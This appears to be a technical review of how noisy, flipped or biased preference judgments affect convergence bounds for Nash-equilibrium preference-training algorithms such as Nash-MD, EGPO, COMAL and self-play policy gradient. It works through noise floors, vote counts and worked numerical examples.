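# How noisy or inconsistent preference feedback affects convergence guarantees in game-theoretic preference optimisation

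## Preference games, oracles and what a convergence guarantee says

Game-theoretic preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses by treating training as a game between two players. Each player submits a policy (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), and its payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response to the other player's. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Researchers have proved that several of these methods converge to such a policy, assuming the judge returns, at least on average, the true probability that people prefer one response to another. Real judgments come from individual people, crowds that disagree, models fitted to human votes, and language models prompted to choose, and all of these depart from the assumption in different ways.

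### Reward models and transitive preferences

The older way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. From many such picks developers fit a reward model, a network that assigns a score to a single response, and they then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. Getting from picks to scores takes a theory of how people choose, and most developers use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′, given prompt x, is

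P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe where the formula comes from. Suppose each response has a fixed utility, the person perceives that utility with a random error, and the person picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula above results. Bradley-Terry is therefore already a model of noise, and a strict one, since it puts every split vote down to random error around one shared score.

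A single score per response forces preferences to be transitive. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the scores must satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C), which implies that most people prefer A to C. But majority preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advice on how to spend a Sunday, where outdoor activities might beat reading, reading might beat television, and television might beat outdoor activities.

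The restriction also rules out some preferences that contain no cycle. Score differences add up, so if A is preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C has to be stronger than either of those. Liu and colleagues construct a case that no reward function fits, in which A beats B with probability 0.575, B beats C with probability 0.575, and A beats C with probability only 0.551.

### The preference game

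In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF), Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replace the reward with a preference model. Given a prompt x and two responses y and y′, the model returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), which they interpret as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. For a fixed prompt, these probabilities form the preference matrix P, with one row and one column per response. The preference oracle is whatever compares the responses, whether a person, a crowd, a fitted model or a model judge. In the formal definition that Liu and colleagues use, the oracle returns 1 with probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) and 0 otherwise, so each query yields a single vote rather than the probability itself.

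Everything else depends on the matrix being antisymmetric, meaning that the probability of preferring y to y′ and the probability of preferring y′ to y sum to one. Each response therefore has a probability of one half against itself. It is convenient to describe an entry by its margin, which is the probability minus one half. If y has a margin of 0.3 against y′, then y′ has a margin of −0.3 against y.

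Averaging the matrix over the responses that two policies produce gives the probability P(π ≻ π′) that policy π wins against policy π′. In the preference game, one player tries to raise this probability and the other tries to lower it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching. Because of antisymmetry, the game is the same for both players, so some equilibrium has both using the same policy, called the Nash policy. The Nash policy wins against itself with probability exactly one half, and no opponent can do better by switching, so it wins at least half the time against every policy. Some authors call it the von Neumann winner or minimax winner. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 ensures that at least one exists.

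In practice, the game usually runs on preferences estimated from data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field's mathematics, describes NLHF in two steps. The first fits a preference model to a dataset of human choices by maximum likelihood, and the second searches for the equilibrium of the game that the fitted model defines. The training algorithm therefore uses only the estimated matrix P-hat, not the true matrix P. Munos and colleagues see an advantage in using a preference model instead of a reward model. They proved that whenever human preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses are in the dataset. A preference model with unlimited data and a perfect fit does not have this problem, although they concede that a real one, trained on finite data, may be more accurate in some regions than in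 others.

In their test on text summarisation, the best variant won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF baseline, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. They warn against concluding from this that the method is better, because the two systems depend on different learned models, whose relative quality is unknown. Other work has nonetheless adopted the framework. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a version that needs no separate preference model, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game to image generators.

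### Three responses in a cycle

If one response beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that response, and the game adds little. Cycles are where it earns its keep. Take three responses, and let response 1 beat response 2 by margin c, response 2 beat response 3 by margin a, and response 3 beat response 1 by margin b, all positive. Suppose the opponent gives the three responses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The expected margins against this opponent are

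response 1: c·p₂ − b·p₃
response 2: a·p₃ − c·p₁
response 3: b·p₁ − a·p₂

At equilibrium no response can have a positive expected margin, and in a cycle this forces all three expected margins to be zero. The solution is p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = a : b : c, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If response 1 starts to beat response 2 more heavily, the extra probability goes to response 3, because response 2 has become a weaker defence against it.

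Liu and colleagues use a game of this type as their test case. Its preference matrix is shown below, with the responses renumbered to follow the cycle. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Response 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Response 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Here c = 0.3, a = 0.4 and b = 0.4, so the Nash policy gives the responses with probabilities 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11, and it ties with each of them.

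A reward model handles cyclic preferences badly. Munos and colleagues describe a population whose combined preferences over three responses form a nearly balanced cycle. The Nash policy spreads its probability almost evenly over the three. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores one response very slightly higher, so a policy that maximises the reward gives only that response, even though it loses to one of the others about two times in three. Nobody in this example has made a mistake. Cycles can arise even when every individual has a consistent ranking, and a preference matrix with a cycle is as valid an input to the game as one without.

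### KL regularisation and exploitability

Most algorithms solve a slightly altered game. They charge each player for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The charge is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is zero when the two coincide. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π, μ) + β·KL(π′, μ).

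Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model is likely to be most accurate on responses similar to those in its training data, and developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique, whereas the original game may have many.

Regularisation gives up the fifty-per-cent guarantee, because the Nash policy of the regularised game can lose more than half the time to some opponents, as Liu and colleagues point out. Against an opponent π′, it wins at least 1/2 − β·KL(π′, μ) of the time, so the guarantee is mostly useful against opponents that behave rather like the reference policy μ. For an opponent that always gives one particular response y, the divergence is log(1/μ(y)). With β = 0.01 and a response to which the reference policy gives probability e^(−10), the win rate is at least 0.4. At e^(−50), a probability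 that a response of a few hundred words can easily have, the bound drops to zero.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium, as the amount by which the best possible opponent's win rate against it exceeds one half. In the cycle above, a policy that always gives response 1 loses to response 3 nine times in ten, so its exploitability is 0.4. A Nash policy of the original game has exploitability zero. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the duality gap, which adds up what each of the two players could gain by switching. In a symmetric game both could gain the same amount, so the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

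### Mirror-descent self-play

The standard way to look for the equilibrium is to let the model play against itself and shift probability towards whatever wins. One round of mirror-descent self-play goes like this. The current policy πₜ produces several responses to a prompt. The oracle compares them in pairs, and the answers give an estimate of P(y ≻ πₜ), the rate at which response y beats the current policy. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses with a high win rate and pulls the result slightly back towards the reference policy. For every response y,

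πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · μ(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η·P(y ≻ πₜ)),

where η is the step size and the sign ∝ means that the new probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The new policy then becomes the opponent for the next round. With β = 0 the pull towards μ disappears.

A language model has too many possible responses to update one by one, so implementations approximate the step by adjusting the network's weights. In the version by Munos and colleagues, the update makes a sampled response y more likely in proportion to its margin over the opponent's response, less a KL term. In both the exact and approximate forms, the oracle affects the update only through the estimated preference, and the convergence rates under noise depend on how errors in that estimate add up over the rounds.

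In the three-response game, Liu and colleagues start from a policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and use η = 0.3. The three responses win against this policy with probabilities 0.39, 0.64 and 0.46. One update with β = 0 moves the policy to about 0.193, 0.313 and 0.494. As response 2 becomes more likely, response 1, which beats it, starts to gain, then response 3, then response 2 again. Liu and colleagues ran this update for thousands of rounds with exact win rates, and therefore no noise, and the policy circled the equilibrium while moving away from it. They also ran an iterated form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, with enough samples per round to make noise negligible. It behaved worse, jumping between policies that each gave one response almost every time. Cycling during training is therefore not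 evidence of a faulty oracle.

### The average policy and the last one

In such a run, the individual policies keep circling, but their average converges. If the algorithm keeps every policy it has produced and answers each prompt with one of them drawn at random, the exploitability of this mixture goes to zero. This is called average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Cai and colleagues place Direct Nash Optimization and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) among the methods with average-iterate guarantees, and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) and COMAL among those with last-iterate guarantees.

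Whether a guarantee covers the average policy or the last one hardly matters for a small table of probabilities, but for a large network it determines whether the theorem applies to the released model. To deploy the average policy, a developer would have to store the network from every round. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a run of 5,000 rounds, the length Liu and colleagues used for their three-response game, would leave some 80 terabytes of weights. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) makes the same objection about storage and computation. Averaging the weights into one network takes less of both, but a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and Munos and colleagues, who tried a variant of this, describe it as only a first-order approximation to the mixture. In practice,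 developers release a single checkpoint from late in the run, which a guarantee about the average does not cover.

There are two main ways to obtain a guarantee for the last policy. One is to accept the regularised game and let the pull towards μ damp the circling. Munos and colleagues do this with an algorithm they call Nash-MD, which changes one detail of the update above: the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Write Dₜ for the KL divergence between the regularised Nash policy and the policy at round t. They proved that

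Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηβ)·Dₜ + 2η².

Each round removes a fraction ηβ of the remaining distance and adds an error that depends on the step size. If the step size shrinks at the right pace, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1 this bound is 800/(T + 1), which takes about 80,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. For the ordinary update with a small fixed step, Liu and colleagues give a faster bound, in which the distance shrinks by a constant factor every round. Both rates get worse as β becomes smaller, but a smaller β brings the regularised equilibrium closer to the original one.

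The other way is to update the reference policy. COMAL, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, solves a regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. In their cyclic three-response game, INPO settled on an exploitable policy, while COMAL reached the Nash policy of the original game. COMAL's convergence theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. This assumption holds in the cyclic game, but it excludes the simplest case, where one response beats all the others.

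These results assume a tabular policy, in which every probability can change independently, and Liu and colleagues state that no comparable result is proved for training an actual network. The bounds above also assume exact win rates in every round. Most important for noisy feedback, the bounds apply to the matrix of the oracle's average answers. If that matrix is P-hat instead of P, and P-hat is antisymmetric, the theorems hold for P-hat and the policy converges to the Nash policy of P-hat. The bounds don't measure how well that policy does under P.

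Experiments can have the same limitation. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, COMAL won more than 60% of comparisons against every rival method, but the oracle that scored the comparisons was the same mixture of two reward models that had supplied the training labels. This is a sensible way to test an optimiser in isolation, though it doesn't test whether people would agree with the oracle.

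### How an oracle can fail

Errors in the oracle's answers fall into two broad classes. Unbiased noise has mean zero, so asking the same question often enough averages it away. Bias is the part that remains however many answers one averages. An oracle can go wrong in at least these ways:

- A single vote returns 1 or 0 where the true probability might be 0.7, which is correct on average and far off each time.
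- Uniform label flips reverse every answer with the same probability q, and so shrink all margins by the factor 1 − 2q.
- Some errors depend on the pair, as when raters favour an assertive response over an accurate one because accuracy is harder to check, a pattern that Kaufmann and colleagues report.
- The answer may depend on which response comes first on the page, in which case the probabilities for the two orders need not sum to one and antisymmetry fails.
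- The oracle may change during the run, because raters tire or revise their preferences as they work, or because somebody tampers with the labels.
- People may simply disagree: Kaufmann and colleagues cite two language-model projects in which pairs of researchers or trained labellers chose the same response only about 73% of the time.

The first of these is unbiased noise. Random label flips, however, bias the average. If the true probability is 0.9 and a tenth of the labels are reversed, the average answer tends to 0.82 as the number of votes grows. Disagreement between people is harder to classify. If P is defined as the preference of a randomly chosen person, two people who vote differently are both reporting correctly, and an error arises only if the voters do not fairly represent the target population.

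The list leaves out cycles because a cycle in the true preference matrix is part of the preferences themselves. But noise can also create cycles. If three responses are equally good and a developer collects one vote on each of the three pairs, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. With more votes on the same pairs, the estimated margins in such an accidental cycle shrink towards zero, while those in a real cycle approach their true values.

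## Proofs for random noise that averages out

A single honest vote is the mildest form of oracle error, because repeated votes on the same pair average out to the true preference probability. An algorithm that takes many small steps might therefore cancel the errors without repeated votes on the same pair. But the error in any one update can be large. In the three-response game above, Liu and colleagues start from a policy against which response 2 wins 64% of the time and response 1 wins 39%. With exact win rates and a step size of 0.3, one update multiplies the odds of response 2 relative to response 1 by exp(0.3 × 0.25), about 1.08. With one vote per response in place of the win rates, the factor is 1.35 if response 2 wins its vote and response 1 loses, 1 if both win or both lose, and 0.74 if response 1 wins and response 2 loses. The last case is a large step in the wrong direction, and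 it happens about 14% of the time.

Whether a long run recovers from such steps depends on the algorithm. The recovery guarantees we can prove also depend, more than one might expect, on how the proof handles the noise.

### Extragradient preference optimisation

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, proved a convergence theorem for preference games that allows for noisy votes. Their algorithm, EGPO, performs the mirror-descent update twice in each round. It starts from the current policy πₜ and computes a trial policy π̃ₜ:

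π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · μ(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η·[P(y ≻ πₜ) + εₜ(y)]).

It then goes back to πₜ and repeats the update, this time with win rates against the trial policy:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · μ(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η·[P(y ≻ π̃ₜ) + ε̃ₜ(y)]).

Here εₜ(y) and ε̃ₜ(y) are the errors in the estimated win rates. The ordinary update uses the opponent's current policy, which in a cyclic game is always slightly out of date, so the policies circle. EGPO damps the circling by using an estimate of the opponent's next policy, but this requires two sets of votes per round.

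The theorem assumes that the error for each response has mean zero given the current policy, that the errors for different responses are independent, and that they are sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ². The last assumption means that an error larger than t has probability at most 2·exp(−t²/(2σ²)), so large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance σ². A single vote satisfies this with σ² = 1/4, and the average of n votes with σ² = 1/(4n). To collect such a vote for response y, a developer draws an opposing response from the current policy and asks an annotator to compare the two.

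The independence assumption is easy to violate, since the natural way to save effort is to compare every candidate with the same opposing response. This matters little, because the proof bounds the largest error by a sum over all responses, and that step also works for correlated errors. The zero-mean assumption matters much more. Zhou and colleagues can make it because their framework has no fitted preference model and defines P as the average of the annotators' votes. A fitted model that is wrong about a pair makes the same error every time, so averaging doesn't remove it.

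Write Dₜ, as before, for the KL divergence between the regularised Nash policy and the policy at round t, and |Y| for the number of possible responses. If the step size η is at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), then on average

D_T ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · D₀ + 4σ²·log(3|Y|)/β.

The bound applies to the final policy. The term containing the starting distance D₀ shrinks by a constant factor every round, at the same rate as without noise. The other term, the noise floor, stays the same however long the run lasts. If the win rates are exact, the noise floor is zero and the distance converges to zero.

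### How high the floor is

Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses and β = 0.1. With one vote per response, the floor is about 34 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). But the untrained reference policy is already within 1/(2β) = 5 nats of the regularised Nash policy. If a player at equilibrium switched to the reference policy, it would lower its win rate by at most one half and remove its entire KL penalty. Since switching cannot benefit a player at equilibrium, the penalty β·KL is at most one half, which gives the 5-nat limit. A bound of 34 nats therefore cannot show whether training helped. It takes seven votes per response to bring the floor below the reference policy's limit, and this number is the same for every β because the floor and the limit both scale with 1/β.

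A floor of 0.01 nats would be useful because, at that distance, the final policy and the regularised Nash policy give any set of responses probabilities that differ by at most 0.07. Any opponent's win rates against the two policies therefore also differ by at most 0.07. Reaching this floor takes about 3,400 votes per response in each half of each update. At the largest step size the theorem permits, 1/21.1, the starting distance of a uniform policy needs up to about 1,150 rounds to shrink to 0.01. The run would use about 78 million votes on one prompt.

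The theorem also bounds the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with a floor of 8σ²·log(3|Y|)/(ηβ²), or roughly 14,000 nats in the same example. The floor for the duality gap of the regularised game is about 71,000, although the gap of the original game cannot exceed 1. The theorem's first bound is the useful one, because a small KL divergence already limits how much any win rate can change.

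All of these are upper bounds, so they don't show that a run with single votes would end up near 34 nats from equilibrium, and there are good reasons to think it would not. In the proof, each round removes a fraction ηβ of the distance and adds at most 4ησ²·log(3|Y|). The two effects balance at the floor, where η cancels, so smaller steps don't lower the floor in the bound. This is odd for errors with mean zero, because smaller steps use more votes for the same total movement, and more votes should average out more of the noise.

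The trouble comes from one inequality. Noise enters the proof through a product of two quantities, the difference between the errors in the two halves of the update and the change in policy between them. Zhou and colleagues bound this product by half the sum of the two squares. But the change in policy is itself roughly proportional to η, and therefore much smaller than the errors. If the squares receive weights proportional to η and 1/η instead of equal weights, the rest of the proof goes through for the same step sizes, and the floor becomes

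8ησ²·log(3|Y|)/β.

The paper does not give this version, but it follows from the paper's inequalities. With the largest permitted step size and one vote per response, the floor drops from 34 nats to 3.2, and about 320 votes per response lower it to 0.01. A developer could also reach 0.01 with one vote per response by cutting the step size to about 0.00015, which lengthens the run to about 370,000 rounds. Either approach uses about 7.4 million votes. If the step size instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the floor disappears and the distance falls like 1/T, still with one vote per response.

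Noise does more harm as β gets smaller. To solve the original game to within a duality gap of ε, Zhou and colleagues use a uniform reference policy and set β = ε/(4·log|Y|). They prove that EGPO then reaches this gap in order 1/(ηε) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, but only for exact win rates. For ten responses and ε = 0.1, the formula gives β ≈ 0.011, at which the stated noise floor for single votes would be over 300 nats.

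There is a further gap between the theorem and a language model. To train a network, Zhou and colleagues rewrite each half of the update as one gradient step on a loss from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method that fits differences in log-probability to differences in win rate. For two responses y and y′, the loss compares

log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y′)/μ(y′))

with the difference between their win rates, divided by β. They prove that single votes can replace the win rates without changing the average gradient. The individual targets become very rough, though. If the two win rates differ by 0.2 and β = 0.1, the correct target is 2, and the votes supply −10, 0 or 10.

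The match with EGPO also requires drawing y and y′ uniformly from all possible responses, nearly all of which would be gibberish. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. This may be a sensible substitute, but the resulting update differs from the one in the theorem.

### Algorithms with proofs for exact win rates

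Zhou and colleagues compare EGPO's guarantees with those of earlier algorithms. These include magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), which has a last-iterate guarantee, and ONPO, an optimistic form of mirror descent that uses the latest win rates to predict the next ones. The table gives this comparison for exact win rates, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Distance from the regularised Nash policy after T rounds | Rounds to a duality gap of ε in the original game | Policy covered |
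|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 1/T | 1/ε² | average |
| Nash-MD | (1 − ηβ)^T + η/β, or 1/T | no result | final |
| SPPO | no result | 1/ε² | average |
| INPO | 1/T | no result | final |
| MPO | (1 + ηβ)^(−T) | converges, no rate | final |
| ONPO | no result | 1/ε | average |
| EGPO | (1 − ηβ)^T | 1/ε | final |

Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified the assumption behind the INPO rate, that the policy stays close to the reference policy throughout training. Their entry for mirror descent is weaker than the constant-factor bound by Liu and colleagues, which covers the final policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* adds a linear rate in the original game for optimistic multiplicative weights, a close relative of ONPO, again with exact win rates.

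In the column on the effect of noise, which the table above omits, every algorithm except EGPO has the entry "Not provided". That was a statement about published theorems in 2025, and it is easy to misread as a sign that the other algorithms are fragile. For Nash-MD, a short calculation fills the gap. Suppose one mirror-descent step uses an estimated win rate g(y) for each response, and every estimate lies between 0 and 1. The step changes the distance from the Nash policy by

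η·(average of g under the starting policy − average of g under the Nash policy)

plus at most η²/8. The expression in brackets is linear in g, so errors with mean zero drop out of its expectation. The limit of η²/8 holds for any numbers between 0 and 1, whether they are probabilities or votes. The recursion that Munos and colleagues proved for exact win rates therefore holds on average with one vote per response, and so does the convergence bound that follows from it. At β = 0.1, the 80,000 rounds that this bound needs for a distance of 0.01 come to 800,000 votes with ten responses. That is around a hundredth of what EGPO's theorem requires, though the comparison is between two proofs and tells us little about which algorithm copes better with noise.

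The average policy needs even less feedback. The same calculation with β = 0, together with a standard bound on the largest of several random sums, shows that after T rounds of mirror descent with single votes the average policy has an expected exploitability of at most √(2·log|Y|/T). For ten responses, 461 rounds and about 4,600 votes bring this bound down to 0.1. For the final policy of Nash-MD to reach the same exploitability, β has to be small enough for the regularised game to resemble the original one, and the bound then requires about 3.4 million rounds. The Nash-MD figure is the same with exact win rates, so the difference comes from requiring a guarantee for the final policy, at least in these bounds, and not from noise.

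A guarantee for the average policy can sometimes be turned into a last-iterate one. If the policy is a table of probabilities, the developer can keep a running average and release it. A more general reduction has each player play its running average in every round. Each player then observes only its win rates against the opponent's average, and has to recover its win rates against the opponent's newest policy by subtracting t − 1 times the previous observation from t times the current one. This is harmless with exact win rates, but with votes it multiplies the noise by about t, so after 1,000 rounds the recovered win rates have errors in the hundreds. A developer who controls both players can avoid the subtraction by collecting votes against the newest policy directly. Neither approach helps with a network, because averaging its weights does not average its policies.

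Noise also limits the fastest rates in the table. ONPO is fast because successive win rates are similar, so it can use the latest ones to predict the next, but a single vote is a poor predictor of the next vote. Any algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² votes to distinguish a margin of ε from a margin of zero (2,500 votes on one pair still leave a standard error of 0.01). Rates such as 1/ε or (1 − ηβ)^T are measured in rounds, and no algorithm can keep them if each round uses a fixed number of votes.

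### Votes on a network's own samples

The results so far assume that every response has its own adjustable probability and receives its own votes. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, work with policies whose probabilities depend on shared parameters, and with votes only on responses that the policy itself has produced. The algorithm, self-play policy gradient, samples a prompt and two responses y and y′ from the current policy and asks for one vote, p, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if y′ wins. It then computes

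A = 1/2 − p + β·[log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y′)/μ(y′))]

and moves the parameters so as to change log π(y) − log π(y′) in proportion to −A. If y wins and the policy has not yet moved from the reference, A is −1/2 and y becomes more likely at the expense of y′. The KL term pushes back once y has gained a lot of probability. Each step averages over a batch of such pairs, and the algorithm clips A to a range from −M to M so that a few extreme log-ratios can't dominate. Apart from the clipping and a constant factor, these are the gradients of Online IPO, an existing training method, so the theorem covers that method too.

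With shared parameters the training objective is no longer convex, and some conditions are unavoidable. A small change in the parameters must cause a small change in the policy, by a factor of at most G. The objective must be smooth. Most important, the gradient must be large wherever the exploitability is large:

squared gradient length + ε_PL ≥ 2m·exploitability.

This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and it rules out places where training could stall far from equilibrium. The constant m measures how strongly the gradient responds, and the slack ε_PL allows for policies that the network cannot represent. Exploitability here refers to the regularised game. Tiapkin and colleagues verify the conditions for a table of softmax probabilities and for a well-behaved class of parameterised policies, but this does not establish that a transformer satisfies them.

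With exact gradients and a fixed step size, the exploitability of the current policy shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a level proportional to ε_PL/m. When gradients are estimated from votes, the step size must fall like 1/t and the batch size must grow in proportion to t. The guarantee for the final policy then holds with high probability, which is stronger than EGPO's guarantee about the average outcome. The bound contains the noise-free rate, the usual noise term for gradient descent, an extra noise term of order 1/(βm·t), and a term for accumulated bias.

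### Why the batches grow

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent under the same condition gets by with a shrinking step size and a fixed batch. The difference here is that exploitability compares the policy with the best response to it, and the best response moves whenever the policy does. A noisy step therefore throws the policy off and also changes the standard of comparison. In the one-step inequality that Tiapkin and colleagues prove, with step size γ and gradient noise ξ, the noise contributes two amounts,

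(3L/2)·γ²·‖ξ‖² and (3G²/(4βm))·γ·‖ξ‖²,

where L measures the smoothness of the objective. The amount with γ² is the usual one, and a shrinking step size takes care of it. The amount with plain γ comes from the moving best response. Each step also removes a fraction γm/2 of the exploitability, and setting this against the plain-γ amount gives a floor of (3G²/(2βm²))·‖ξ‖², in which the step size has cancelled. Once again smaller steps don't help. Averaging over B pairs divides ‖ξ‖² by B, so the bound goes to zero only if the batches keep growing.

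Tiapkin and colleagues observe that EGPO's theorem implicitly requires growing batches for the same reason. The reweighted inequality above removes that requirement for a table of probabilities. Their own proof leaves open whether something similar would work with shared parameters, although they suggest variance reduction, a family of techniques that reuse old gradients, as a way to lower the number of votes.

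If the batch size at step t is proportional to t, the number of votes used in a run of T steps is proportional to T². For a single prompt with tabular probabilities, reaching an exploitability of ε takes about 1/ε steps and 1/ε² votes, which matches the statistical limit. Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many votes. With many prompts and shared parameters, the proven figures are 1/ε² steps and 1/ε⁴ votes, so the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many votes.

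The two cases differ because of clipping. For some prompts, the reference policy may give certain responses a tiny probability, which makes the log-ratios in A extremely variable, so the clipping range has to widen quickly as ε falls. The better rate returns if the average of 1/μ_min over prompts is finite, where μ_min is the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response to a prompt. If long responses have probabilities around e^(−50), as in the earlier example, this average is above 10²¹. Even if it is finite, a rate with such a large constant is of little practical use.

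Growing the batches does not reduce bias. If b is the systematic error in the gradient, the same inequality leaves a floor of up to 3‖b‖²/m, plus 1.5·ε_PL/m for the slack. In the paper, b comes from clipping, and developers can reduce it by widening the clipping range. An oracle that is wrong on average would also add to b, and nothing in the algorithm would reduce that part.

### The stability condition and the proximal-point version

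The theorem for self-play policy gradient also requires βm ≥ G², which roughly ensures that when the policy moves, its best response moves less. This is hard to satisfy with softmax probabilities. The gradient for a response is proportional to its current probability, so m is tiny when some responses are very unlikely, and β has to be large to compensate. But a large β limits how much the policy can learn, because the odds between two responses under the regularised Nash policy differ from those under the reference policy by a factor of at most e^(1/β). This bound is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 2.7 at β = 1.

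Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether the condition is necessary. They cite an earlier analysis that did not require it, for a similar algorithm that adjusts the probabilities directly. But in small numerical games, they found that exploitability could rise during training when β was small.

Their remedy is the proximal-point method, which replaces one hard game with a series of easier ones. At outer step k, each player has the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from μ, and a second penalty of strength β/η for moving away from the latest outer policy πₖ, where η is the outer step size. Together, these are equivalent to a single penalty of strength β·(1 + 1/η) for moving away from a blend of μ and πₖ. Self-play policy gradient solves this game approximately, the solution becomes πₖ₊₁, and the process repeats. The stability condition now applies to the combined strength, which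 is 1 when β = 0.1 and η = 1/9, for example. Despite the stronger penalty, the process still heads for the equilibrium of the game with β = 0.1, because the blend moves along with the solutions.

The distance after k outer steps is at most

(1 + η/2)^(−k) · D₀ + 2ε_PP/β²,

where ε_PP measures how imprecisely the inner games are solved. In the example, about 100 outer steps reduce a distance of 2.3 nats to 0.01. At the exact solution of an inner game, a certain gradient has the same value for every response, and ε_PP is the square of half the spread between its largest and smallest values. At β = 0.1, a floor of 0.01 nats allows a half-spread of about 0.007. At β = 0.01 it allows 0.0007. Smaller values of β therefore require more accurate inner solutions, and through them more votes. In terms of ε alone, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the total numbers of steps and votes are of the same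 order as before, for any β up to 1.

Nash Prox, the version they recommend in practice, drops the separate inner games and updates the second anchor as a moving average of the current network's weights. This is much simpler to run, but the convergence theorem does not cover it.

### Comparisons that reveal only a direction

*Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) uses a different noise model. It studies continuous games, where each player chooses a point in some region instead of a probability for each response. In each round, each player makes one comparison between two of its own actions that are close together, while the other players' actions stay fixed. The answer is correct with probability 1/2 + ν, regardless of the size of the difference between the two actions, so ν = 1/2 − q, where q is the flip rate.

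The algorithm compares a small move in a random direction with the opposite move and steps towards the winner. It divides the step size by 2ν to undo the shrinkage that flipped answers cause, so ν must be known. Against any opponents, a player's regret after T rounds is at most of order R·√(dT)/ν, where R is the width of the region and d its dimension. (Regret here depends only on the direction in which each player wants to move, since comparisons of this kind carry no other information.) The average regret per round goes to zero with only one comparison per round. Flipping 10% of the answers raises the bound by a factor of 1.25, which takes about 1.6 times as many rounds to offset. Flipping 40% raises it fivefold and takes 25 times as many rounds.

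Convergence of the final actions to equilibrium is harder to guarantee. Barakat proves it, with probability one, for ordinal potential games, in which a single function increases whenever any player improves its own payoff. A preference game with a cycle has no such function, because two players who take turns switching to the response that beats the other's current one will go round the cycle forever, improving their own payoff with each switch. The result therefore doesn't cover games in which the Nash policy has to mix several responses, nor does it cover KL regularisation.

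This noise model also fits preference games poorly because the Nash policy depends on the sizes of the margins. In the three-response game, the unequal margins give probabilities of 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11. If annotators picked the majority's favourite with the same probability on every pair, their votes would average out to three equal margins, and even an algorithm that cancelled all the random noise would converge to a probability of 1/3 for each response.

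## How far the equilibrium moves when the preference probabilities are wrong

An error in the oracle's average answers changes the equilibrium that training aims for, while zero-mean noise only slows training. If training converges perfectly to the Nash policy of a mistaken matrix P-hat, we can measure the error by how often that policy loses under the true matrix P, or by how much it differs from the true Nash policy. These two measures can give very different results.

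### The loss in win rate is small

Let ε be the largest error in any entry of P-hat, and let π̂ be the Nash policy of P-hat. Under P-hat, π̂ wins at least half the time against every response. Its win rate against a response y′ is the average of the entries for y ≻ y′, with y drawn from π̂. Replacing P-hat with the true probabilities P lowers each entry by at most ε, so it lowers the average by at most ε. The true win rate of π̂ is therefore at least 1/2 − ε against every response, and its exploitability under P is at most ε.

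This bound comes from a short derivation, not a published theorem. The reasoning extends to any policy because replacing one matrix with the other changes the policy's exploitability by at most ε. If training stops at an exploitability of 0.02 in the mistaken game and no entry is off by more than 0.05 (ε = 0.05), no opponent beats the policy more than 57% of the time.

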